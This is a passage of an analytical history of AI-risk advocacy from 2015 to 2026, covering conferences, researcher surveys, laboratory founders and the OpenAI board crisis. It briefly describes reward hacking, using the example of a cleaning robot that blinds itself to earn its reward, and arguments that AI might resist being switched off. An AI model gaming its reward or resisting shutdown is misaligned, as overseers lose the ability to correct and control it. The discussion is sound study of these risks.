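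An earlier meeting at Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on real limits. As a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out, biologists met there in 1975 and ruled out several kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The American government's medical research agency then issued guidelines, and laboratories that depended on its money had a strong reason to comply. The AI researchers who met there in 2017 named no experiment they would stop doing, and no funder or government turned their principles into conditions.

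### The return to Puerto Rico

The 2019 conference was openly about AGI, the main concern of the people at MIRI and FHI. The conference titles had moved in that direction, from "The Future of AI" in 2015 to "Beneficial AI" in 2017 and "Beneficial AGI" in 2019. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, explained that other groups had begun working on the safety of present and near-future AI, which left FLI free to look further ahead. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference* (2019) describes a two-day technical workshop and two and a half days of wider discussion, but no new letter or set of principles.

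The guests now included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who spoke on a panel about possible paths to AGI. This was a useful addition, since Alexander had noticed in 2017 that almost everyone was American or European and that the group lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers who might help prevent an arms race.

### Was 2015 a turning point?

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, thought so. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he had arrived in Puerto Rico expecting to argue about whether superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found that people quickly agreed there were serious challenges ahead and wanted to work on them together. Russell and Bart Selman, both on the organising committee, later became research advisers to MIRI. Soares was about to ask MIRI's supporters for money, so he had a reason to sound optimistic. Elsewhere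 that year, writing as So8res, he was less sure, saying the new interest might turn out to be a "nice fad" or bring in billions of dollars.

The meeting probably led to the letter, and the letter probably affected the timing of Musk's gift. The case that the meeting caused the wider change in mood is weaker, because *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier and machine learning was improving quickly. When the letter appeared, CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, published a post that explained the timing by pointing to the success of deep learning. Researchers would probably have started to discuss the dangers more openly within a few years anyway, though perhaps without a grant competition ready for them.

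### Who was missing?

The same Cambridge post argued that the public should be represented when people discuss and decide these matters. FLI did invite some outsiders to Asilomar, including the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division, as well as Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, two well-known critics of the AI industry. But the panels on jobs consisted entirely of academics and technology executives. Alexander heard economists recommend teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to write software, and the programme included no truck drivers who could point out the problems with this idea.

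FLI defends such meetings by saying that experts from different places understand each other better after talking in person. That is a good reason to hold a private seminar on a technical problem, but a much weaker one for letting the guests write principles about sharing the world's wealth. FLI could have asked a wider group to help draft the principles, but it opened them to online discussion only after the guests had voted.

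### What outsiders cannot check

FLI published the conferences' programmes, many of the slides and the names of the people in the group photographs. After Asilomar it also put most of the talks and panels online, with the speakers' permission. Most speakers either no longer needed secrecy by 2017 or had said nothing in the main sessions that required it.

Outsiders cannot tell from the conversations on the beach who objected to the letter, whether researchers changed their minds or only went along with the group, or whether laboratory leaders made each other any promises, because most of the detailed accounts come from organisers, grant recipients and grateful guests. Alexander, who was more irreverent than most, wrote that Asilomar had made it look as if everyone valued safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

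FLI's list of people who declined its invitations would help more than a transcript. If many prominent researchers stayed away because they thought the subject was silly, the agreement that impressed Soares was partly a result of who came.

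## Were machine learning researchers won over before 2023?

FLI's conferences reached a few hundred people. The profession was far larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. Most of these people would never be invited to FLI's Puerto Rico conference, so advocates needed other ways to reach them.

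The answer also depends on what counts as being won over. A researcher could believe that AI posed a real chance of human extinction and still keep improving image recognition. Surveys suggest that support for safety research became common well before 2023. There is much less evidence that researchers became more afraid of extinction or changed what they worked on.

### A cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence

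*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was the best-known attempt to present AI risk as ordinary engineering. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and four of them belonged to Karnofsky's circle of friends and advisers. They wrote that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and that it was usually more productive to discuss accidents in modern machine learning. They used "accident" to mean unintended harm from a system whose designers had given it the wrong objective or made a mistake in training it.

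Their main example was a robot that cleans an office. They used it to illustrate five problems:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people don't have time to check every decision.
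- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

These problems are harder than they look. A programmer could take points away for breaking a vase, but could not list everything else the robot might break. One alternative is to penalise any change, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. The robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. The programmer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful, for example if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

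A graduate student could work on a problem like this without having any opinion about superintelligence. The work could still be useful later, because a robot that blinds itself to earn its reward is a small version of an AI that tampers with its own reward sensor. Within days of the paper's release, Karnofsky linked to it in his 2016 statement as a fuller account of the technical problems researchers could start on.

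People could work on robustness without fearing a catastrophe, just as they could sign FLI's open letter without fearing one, so more papers on robustness did not mean that more people shared that fear.

The framing also had critics who cared more about present harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks did not adequately address. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by the step in the technical design that went wrong, which leaves little room for cases such as a company knowingly selling a system for a job it cannot do.

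### Booths, workshops and a trusted insider

Advocates also went to the conferences that researchers already attended. In January 2015 Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to Conn. That July, FLI had a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where its staff talked to hundreds of researchers. In December it helped organise a symposium at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference.

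Russell was especially useful because he had written a standard textbook, which made him hard to dismiss as an outsider who didn't understand the field. He also put the problem briefly, saying that a machine that pursues a goal literally will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Workshops at the main conferences could give the subject some standing, because machine learning researchers value conference papers more than journal articles. Dewey mentioned one, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Open Philanthropy also held a workshop, where professors gave talks about making AI do what people intend. Dewey was pleased by how quickly they took up the subject, but the guests either had Open Philanthropy grants or might get one, so they had a good reason to show interest.

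He had the most hope for doctoral students, who had more freedom to explore and whole careers ahead of them. But only 40 fellowships followed, while thousands of people published at these conferences.

### Twenty-five conversations

In the spring of 2016 Open Philanthropy sought the views of researchers outside its own network, particularly sceptics and critics. It asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by May. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at company laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

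Most of these people had not thought much about AI risk. Those who had a view generally supported Open Philanthropy's goals, and only a couple were highly sceptical, fewer than Karnofsky had expected. But a few well-known researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk to him.

The conversations were a sensible precaution but poor evidence of opinion in the field. If even five of the ten missing people were strong sceptics, about seven of the 35 would have been, or one in five. Someone talking to a wealthy funder about its plans for the field also has a reason to be agreeable. Open Philanthropy kept the conversations confidential, which may have made people more candid but prevents outsiders from judging how firm the support was. The most useful finding was probably that few researchers had a settled opinion, since people who haven't thought about a subject are easier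 to persuade than people who have rejected it.

Dewey reported a wide range of views a year later. Some researchers thought AI had to do what its operators want to be useful at all, so companies would solve the problem in the normal course of business. Others saw many unsolved problems and had no idea how to begin on them. Most were somewhere in between.

### What the surveys found

Surveys reached far more people. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the 2012 and 2013 survey that Karnofsky had given little weight. The survey is a weak baseline because few respondents were leading AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts only 29 of the 170 respondents among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

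A better series began in 2016, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NIPS and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar survey from the autumn of 2019. AI Impacts repeated many of its 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023.

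| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Want safety prioritised more | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | 48% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, including some from the 2016 survey | 524 (17%) | 68%, with a different definition | No comparable figure |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 69% | 5% |
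| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 70% | 5% |

For the last column, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The surveys gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. ChatGPT had been out for two years when respondents answered, so the results can't show what researchers believed before 2023.

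### Support for safety research rose early

The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from about half in 2016 to more than two-thirds in 2022. The 2022 survey ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain the rise. The rise is the best evidence that outreach worked, because it coincided with FLI's later conferences, "Concrete Problems" and Open Philanthropy's first grants.

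But a researcher with no interest in extinction could easily support more safety research, because the surveys defined it broadly. AI Impacts defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI instead of improving its abilities. Its examples included long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier to understand and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. Zhang and colleagues' definition was at least as broad and included making systems more robust and trustworthy.

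Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage particular problems over the next ten years. Their top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, privacy, and mass surveillance. They rated keeping AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values as significantly less important than the American public did. This is awkward for the strategy of focusing on researchers, which assumed that they would understand the danger better than the public.

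Researchers had not started to expect powerful AI sooner, either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on the forecasting half of the 2019 survey, reports a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2016 forecast. Among people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although that group was small and the change could be due to chance. Respondents were also fairly optimistic about how such AI would affect society.

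Outreach probably contributed to the rise in support, but so did well-publicised failures of AI systems and the growth of research on robustness. A popular topic in that research was how changes to a picture that no person could see could make an AI mistake a panda for something else. The surveys can't separate these causes.

### Fear of extinction stayed the same

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. By this measure, the typical researcher was no more worried after seven years of outreach and the arrival of ChatGPT.

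Five per cent is still high. Few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing, and by 2016 many researchers already thought humanity faced similar odds. Early advocates may have overestimated how many researchers thought the danger was absurd. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 per cent chance.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts asked some people how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. But the second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a result. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the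 risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

Comparing the surveys over time is more useful, because the wording stayed much the same. The average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, although answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed. The date by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then to 2047 in 2023. Many researchers came to think powerful AI was closer because of the new models, but the typical researcher didn't become more pessimistic about how it would turn out.

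In mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked language researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents in its target group, 36 per cent agreed. These were the people who knew language models best. However, "plausible" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a serious expectation, and only about one in twenty of the eligible researchers replied.

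### Who didn't answer?

At least 79 per cent of the people contacted for each AI Impacts survey did not respond. AI Impacts tried to keep people with strong views from being overrepresented by saying little about the content in its invitations and, in 2023, by paying each respondent $50. Only about 10 per cent of respondents that year had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so committed activists did not dominate the sample.

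Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to a talk about extinction are a much more extreme group than people who answer a vague email about AI progress, but the example shows why the missing answers matter.

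A rough calculation shows how much they might matter here. Suppose that people who ignored the survey were only half as likely as respondents to want more priority for safety. The true share in 2016 would then have been

(0.21 × 48) + (0.79 × 24) = 29 per cent.

In 2023 it would have been

(0.15 × 70) + (0.85 × 35) = 40 per cent.

Support would still have risen substantially, but supporters would have been a minority in both years. The assumption is only illustrative, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias.

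The more serious problem for judging elite persuasion is that the surveys are least informative about senior people and company staff, whom advocates most wanted to persuade. In 2016 respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of those who didn't reply. In 2023 researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely.

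The organisations that wanted to persuade researchers also paid for much of this survey work. FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey. Open Philanthropy also funded the 2023 survey and was among the funders of the survey by Zhang and colleagues. In 2023 AI Impacts published its questions, analysis plan and anonymous answers so that critics could check the results. But few people outside this circle thought such surveys were worth paying for.

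### Did they change what they worked on?

The 2016 survey included a summary of Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal. Of those who answered, 39 per cent called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 63 per cent said that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8 per cent said it was more valuable. A researcher could reasonably hold both opinions by thinking that the problem would matter one day but that nobody could do much about it yet.

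By 2023 the share of respondents who thought the problem important had risen to 54 per cent, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, up from 33 per cent. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. Part of the rise may have come after ChatGPT, so it can't all be credited to earlier outreach.

Estimates of how many people worked on safety depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2019, when Zhang and colleagues asked about AI safety in their broad sense, 15 per cent of respondents chose "very familiar (worked on the topic)". Using a narrower definition, Hilton (2022) estimated in *Preventing an AI-Related Catastrophe* that around 400 people in the world worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe. Some of them worked on policy, but even if all 400 had been machine learning researchers, they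 would have equalled less than 2 per cent of the authors at the six venues that year.

Researchers were willing to act on other concerns. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military project called Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, 31 per cent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, though people do not always do what they say in surveys. No staff campaign comparable to the Maven petition took place over AI risk before 2023.

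### What happened in one-to-one talks

Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, tried persuasion on a larger scale than Open Philanthropy had. In 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked when they expected very general AI, explained why such a system might pursue the wrong goal or resist being switched off, and asked for their objections. More than half accepted each argument at some point in the conversation.

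Gates contacted them again some months later. About half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly one in seven said it had led them to do something new at work. If the answers are accurate, this is an impressive result for an hour's conversation. But people like to please a friendly interviewer, nobody checked the reported changes at work, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed.

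Gates and Collin Burns then asked a smaller group of researchers to read and judge several introductions to AI risk. The readers preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, such as Steinhardt's essays, to long philosophical arguments. This supports the approach of "Concrete Problems" and suggests that some of the arguments that had moved donors, including Bostrom's, were poorly suited to machine learning researchers.

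### Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 the AI risk field gained the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names both among the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation.

Hinton had known the argument for years. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at the Royal Society in London. Hinton was pessimistic about how people would use very powerful AI, but he did not expect it before 2070 and said the prospect of discovery was too attractive to give up.

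When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to know much more than any one person, so he concluded that computers might have a better way of learning than brains do. By his own account, the new models changed his mind about how much time was left, and he did not credit anyone's outreach.

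Bengio had much more contact with advocates. In 2017 he went to the Asilomar conference, and his group in Montreal received a large grant from Open Philanthropy for work on AI safety. Dewey hoped the grant would draw the group's new students into that work. Yet Bengio has written that he did not take the danger seriously enough until after ChatGPT appeared, although he had encountered the arguments years before. He has suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm. He had also thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he began to think it might come within 5 to 20 years.

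If these accounts are right, outreach alone would not have persuaded either man by 2023, but it may still have affected what they did next. A scientist who became alarmed in 2010 would have found few colleagues and little technical research, and might well have been ridiculed. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio could draw on a developed set of arguments, talk to researchers who had worked on the problem for years and sign statements that others had organised. Bengio also had students who were interested in safety before he was.

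People don't always remember accurately why they changed their minds, and a scientist may prefer to credit evidence from his own field rather than a philosopher or a donor. But both men named the same cause, it fits the timing, and surveys show that many other researchers brought their forecasts forward in the same year.

### The sceptics and the employees

LeCun had signed FLI's letter, attended Asilomar, and seen the same new models as Hinton and Bengio, but neither the outreach nor the technology persuaded him that AI was likely to wipe out humanity.

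Many less famous researchers were also unconvinced. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely of eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043. This trait is central to many arguments that AI could cause extinction, so doubting that AI will have it is a coherent reason to worry less.

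Some researchers may be sceptical because they have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In 2023, people who had thought more about the question also gave a higher median chance of extinction, 9 per cent against 5. But this doesn't show that thinking about the risk makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

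By 2026 concern had spread inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute's newsletter summarised as asking for "a slowdown option". In a 2023 survey of researchers, 35 per cent had already said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress.

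The letter shows that many people close to the technology were willing to sign a request that could cost their employers money. It is weak evidence that outreach before 2023 had persuaded them, because they had since watched AI improve for more than three years, and some had probably joined a laboratory because they were already worried. They also asked for less than the Google employees who petitioned the company in 2018 to leave Project Maven. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, and they could keep building the next model in the meantime.

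## Did courting laboratory leaders make AI development safer?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked for people who had heard about AI risk long before most of their staff. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed the danger before they had a product, and several of them knew the people who were trying to spread concern about it. Those contacts may have made the companies more careful, but they also helped the companies find money and staff, which may have brought dangerous AI closer.

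### DeepMind's investors and its terms with Google

Shane Legg needed little persuading that AI was dangerous. In 2011, a year after he helped start DeepMind, he told an interviewer that AI was his biggest worry for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind had trouble raising money because few investors would then fund research on AGI. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The database entry is weak evidence, but it fits other accounts of the introduction.

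Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, but later than people sometimes claim. In what is evidently his own comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he missed the first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. A stake that small might get an investor some conversations with the founders, but no control.

The conditions that DeepMind's founders sought when they sold the company to Google in 2014 do not seem to have restrained Google for long. Google paid a reported £400 million, and the founders asked for a ban on military use of their technology and for an ethics and safety board. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, pressed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, with Musk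 among its members, and a few months later Musk helped launch a rival. DeepMind then spent years asking for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to build weapons.

Hassabis himself lasted longer, running the laboratory inside Google for twelve years. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he is giving up that job to become chairman, while Google is struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. He will also take the title of chief scientist, so he may keep some influence. But advocates who relied on a sympathetic chief executive at the laboratory must now hope that his successor agrees with him.

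### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI's founders had read the arguments about AI risk. Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended FLI's first conference in January 2015. A month later, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*.

Emails made public through Musk's suit against OpenAI show that on 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed five people to govern the project, including Musk, Bill Gates and Moskovitz. In November he planned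 bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Altman moved from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it first" without considering whether a second project would make the first one hurry. The second project had that effect almost at once. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to OpenAI's new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

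A correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that giving away AI research could make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right policy until then, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." They evidently understood the safety argument and had already planned with it in mind. In March, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to a fact checker for *Wired* magazine, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be in the longer term. Musk approved the wording.

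OpenAI's and Musk's later accounts need more caution, since each side was trying to win a lawsuit. OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that its one mission had always been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity, and that Musk had pledged $1 billion. In testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Musk traced the company's origin to an argument in which Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. The emails are better evidence than either account because they were not written for a jury, although lawyers chose which ones to release.

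The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust question remained open. OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence that by 2018 Musk himself had accepted that the company would probably need a for-profit arm to attract investors.

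### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic. Its first investors came largely from the circle that had funded AI safety, so people who had paid for research on the dangers of AI now owned part of a company building it. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, which Moskovitz joined. Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the next year.

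In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and that he soon realised it would also bring serious risks. He came to believe that the size of those risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI. In the first part, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that Anthropic wanted to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, by showing that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially.

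Courting laboratory leaders is supposed to make AI development safer partly through hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice because they don't want to lose the next candidate. This mechanism is plausible, but it works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and only while the companies are short of talented people.

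### What each reading predicts

Outreach may have made AI development safer by persuading laboratory leaders to take the danger seriously, create safety teams and publish safety policies. If so, we would expect rivals to copy the most careful laboratory, and convinced leaders to accept real losses when safety and business conflict. But outreach may instead have convinced ambitious people that AGI was possible and would decide the future. In that case, we would expect them to start new laboratories, each citing the danger of leaving AGI to the existing ones, and to keep their promises only until doing so becomes expensive.

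Both sets of predictions have been fairly accurate. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that linked more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. Meta followed in 2025, even though Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016. If a company will publish a safety policy even when its leader is unconvinced, the policy is weak evidence that anybody persuaded its leader.

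The prediction about new laboratories came true twice. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they feared Google, and Amodei's group left OpenAI to build AI their own way. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to one of his fiercest critics, but he was in a good position to know why he had helped start OpenAI.

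The release of ChatGPT shows how a careful laboratory can speed up a race without meaning to. In 2022 Anthropic held back its own chatbot, partly to avoid setting off a race. *Book review* recounts from Mallaby's book that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. Mallaby concludes that after consumers embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his book is well informed about DeepMind but may be less fair to its competitors.

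Safety research itself could support either side of the argument. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others developed a way to train AI from human feedback. People compare two pieces of a system's behaviour and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways the second model predicts people will prefer. They wanted a way to give AI goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, which made them better behaved and also much easier to sell. Without it, ChatGPT would have been a much worse product.

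The worked example of persuading laboratory leaders left out the chance that outreach creates another laboratory. With five laboratories, approaching one leader cut the risk by 0.6 points. Suppose that one more competitor raises the risk by 2 points, because everyone hurries, and that an approach has a probability p of leading somebody to start one. The net gain is then

0.6 − (p × 2) percentage points.

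The approach does more harm than good if p is above 30 per cent. With only two laboratories, the gain before subtracting the harm is 1.5 points, so p would have to exceed 75 per cent. Nobody has measured these figures, but in this example a fairly modest chance of founding a competitor can cancel the benefit.

We can't know how AI would have developed without the outreach. Large companies were already investing in deep learning after its successes in 2012, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. The technology would therefore probably have arrived anyway, and OpenAI probably sped up its public release more than the underlying science. We can only guess whether the delay without the outreach would have been one year or five, and whether it would have helped.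 A later start with cheaper and more plentiful chips might have led to faster progress afterwards, under leaders who had never thought about the danger.

### What Karnofsky's board seat achieved

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 under the terms of Open Philanthropy's grant. While he was there, OpenAI adopted a charter promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. An outside director worried about AI risk would want such a promise, but it is hard to tell how much credit he deserves without knowing what each director proposed. He was also on the board in 2019, when OpenAI created its profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, which made it more dependent on commercial success.

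Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board did not keep the safety researchers he trusted most at the company. Dario Amodei's group left to start Anthropic, whose founders included Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and friends of his, so he could hardly go on overseeing its main competitor. This ended the partnership that was meant to bring Open Philanthropy close to the most important laboratory.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later in 2021. The board used its power most dramatically after Karnofsky left.

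### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, and its members did not have to put investors first. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever, removed Altman. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Five days later Altman was back in charge. Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever, who had signed the letter and said he regretted his part, lost his seat.

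A law firm's review for the new board concluded that the old one had removed Altman because of a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors cannot oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them.

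Evidence from Musk's suit supports the complaint about trust. Sutskever testified that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described Altman as saying one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. When asked in court whether he was honest, Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes.

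The directors who removed Altman had little to gain personally, so they most likely acted on some kind of belief. The employees' motives are harder to separate. Many admired Altman, and many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, so there were both personal and financial reasons to want him back. A clean test would need a case in which the employees had to choose between loyalty and money.

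Legal control gave the board little power once employees could leave for Microsoft. Advocates had worked to place sympathetic people on the board but had no comparable support among the staff. The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain their actions. A board that faced a clear safety emergency and told everyone what it was might have won.

### The safety staff who left

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, had left in April. He was prepared to lose most of his family's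 wealth to avoid signing an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company.

These people plainly meant what they said, because some of them gave up a great deal to leave. They are the clearest sign that outreach and field-building had put committed people inside the laboratories. But each departure also left a company with one fewer worried person when, by their own account, it needed more, and several went on to help a competitor. Anthropic has since had departures too, including that of its researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits that warning with making concern about safety mainstream.

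### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company that stops work after an accident may believe in the danger, fear losing customers or fear regulators, and its public statement will sound much the same in each case. To judge the company's motive, it helps to know whether outsiders had already found the problem and whether the company gave up something a purely commercial rival would have kept.

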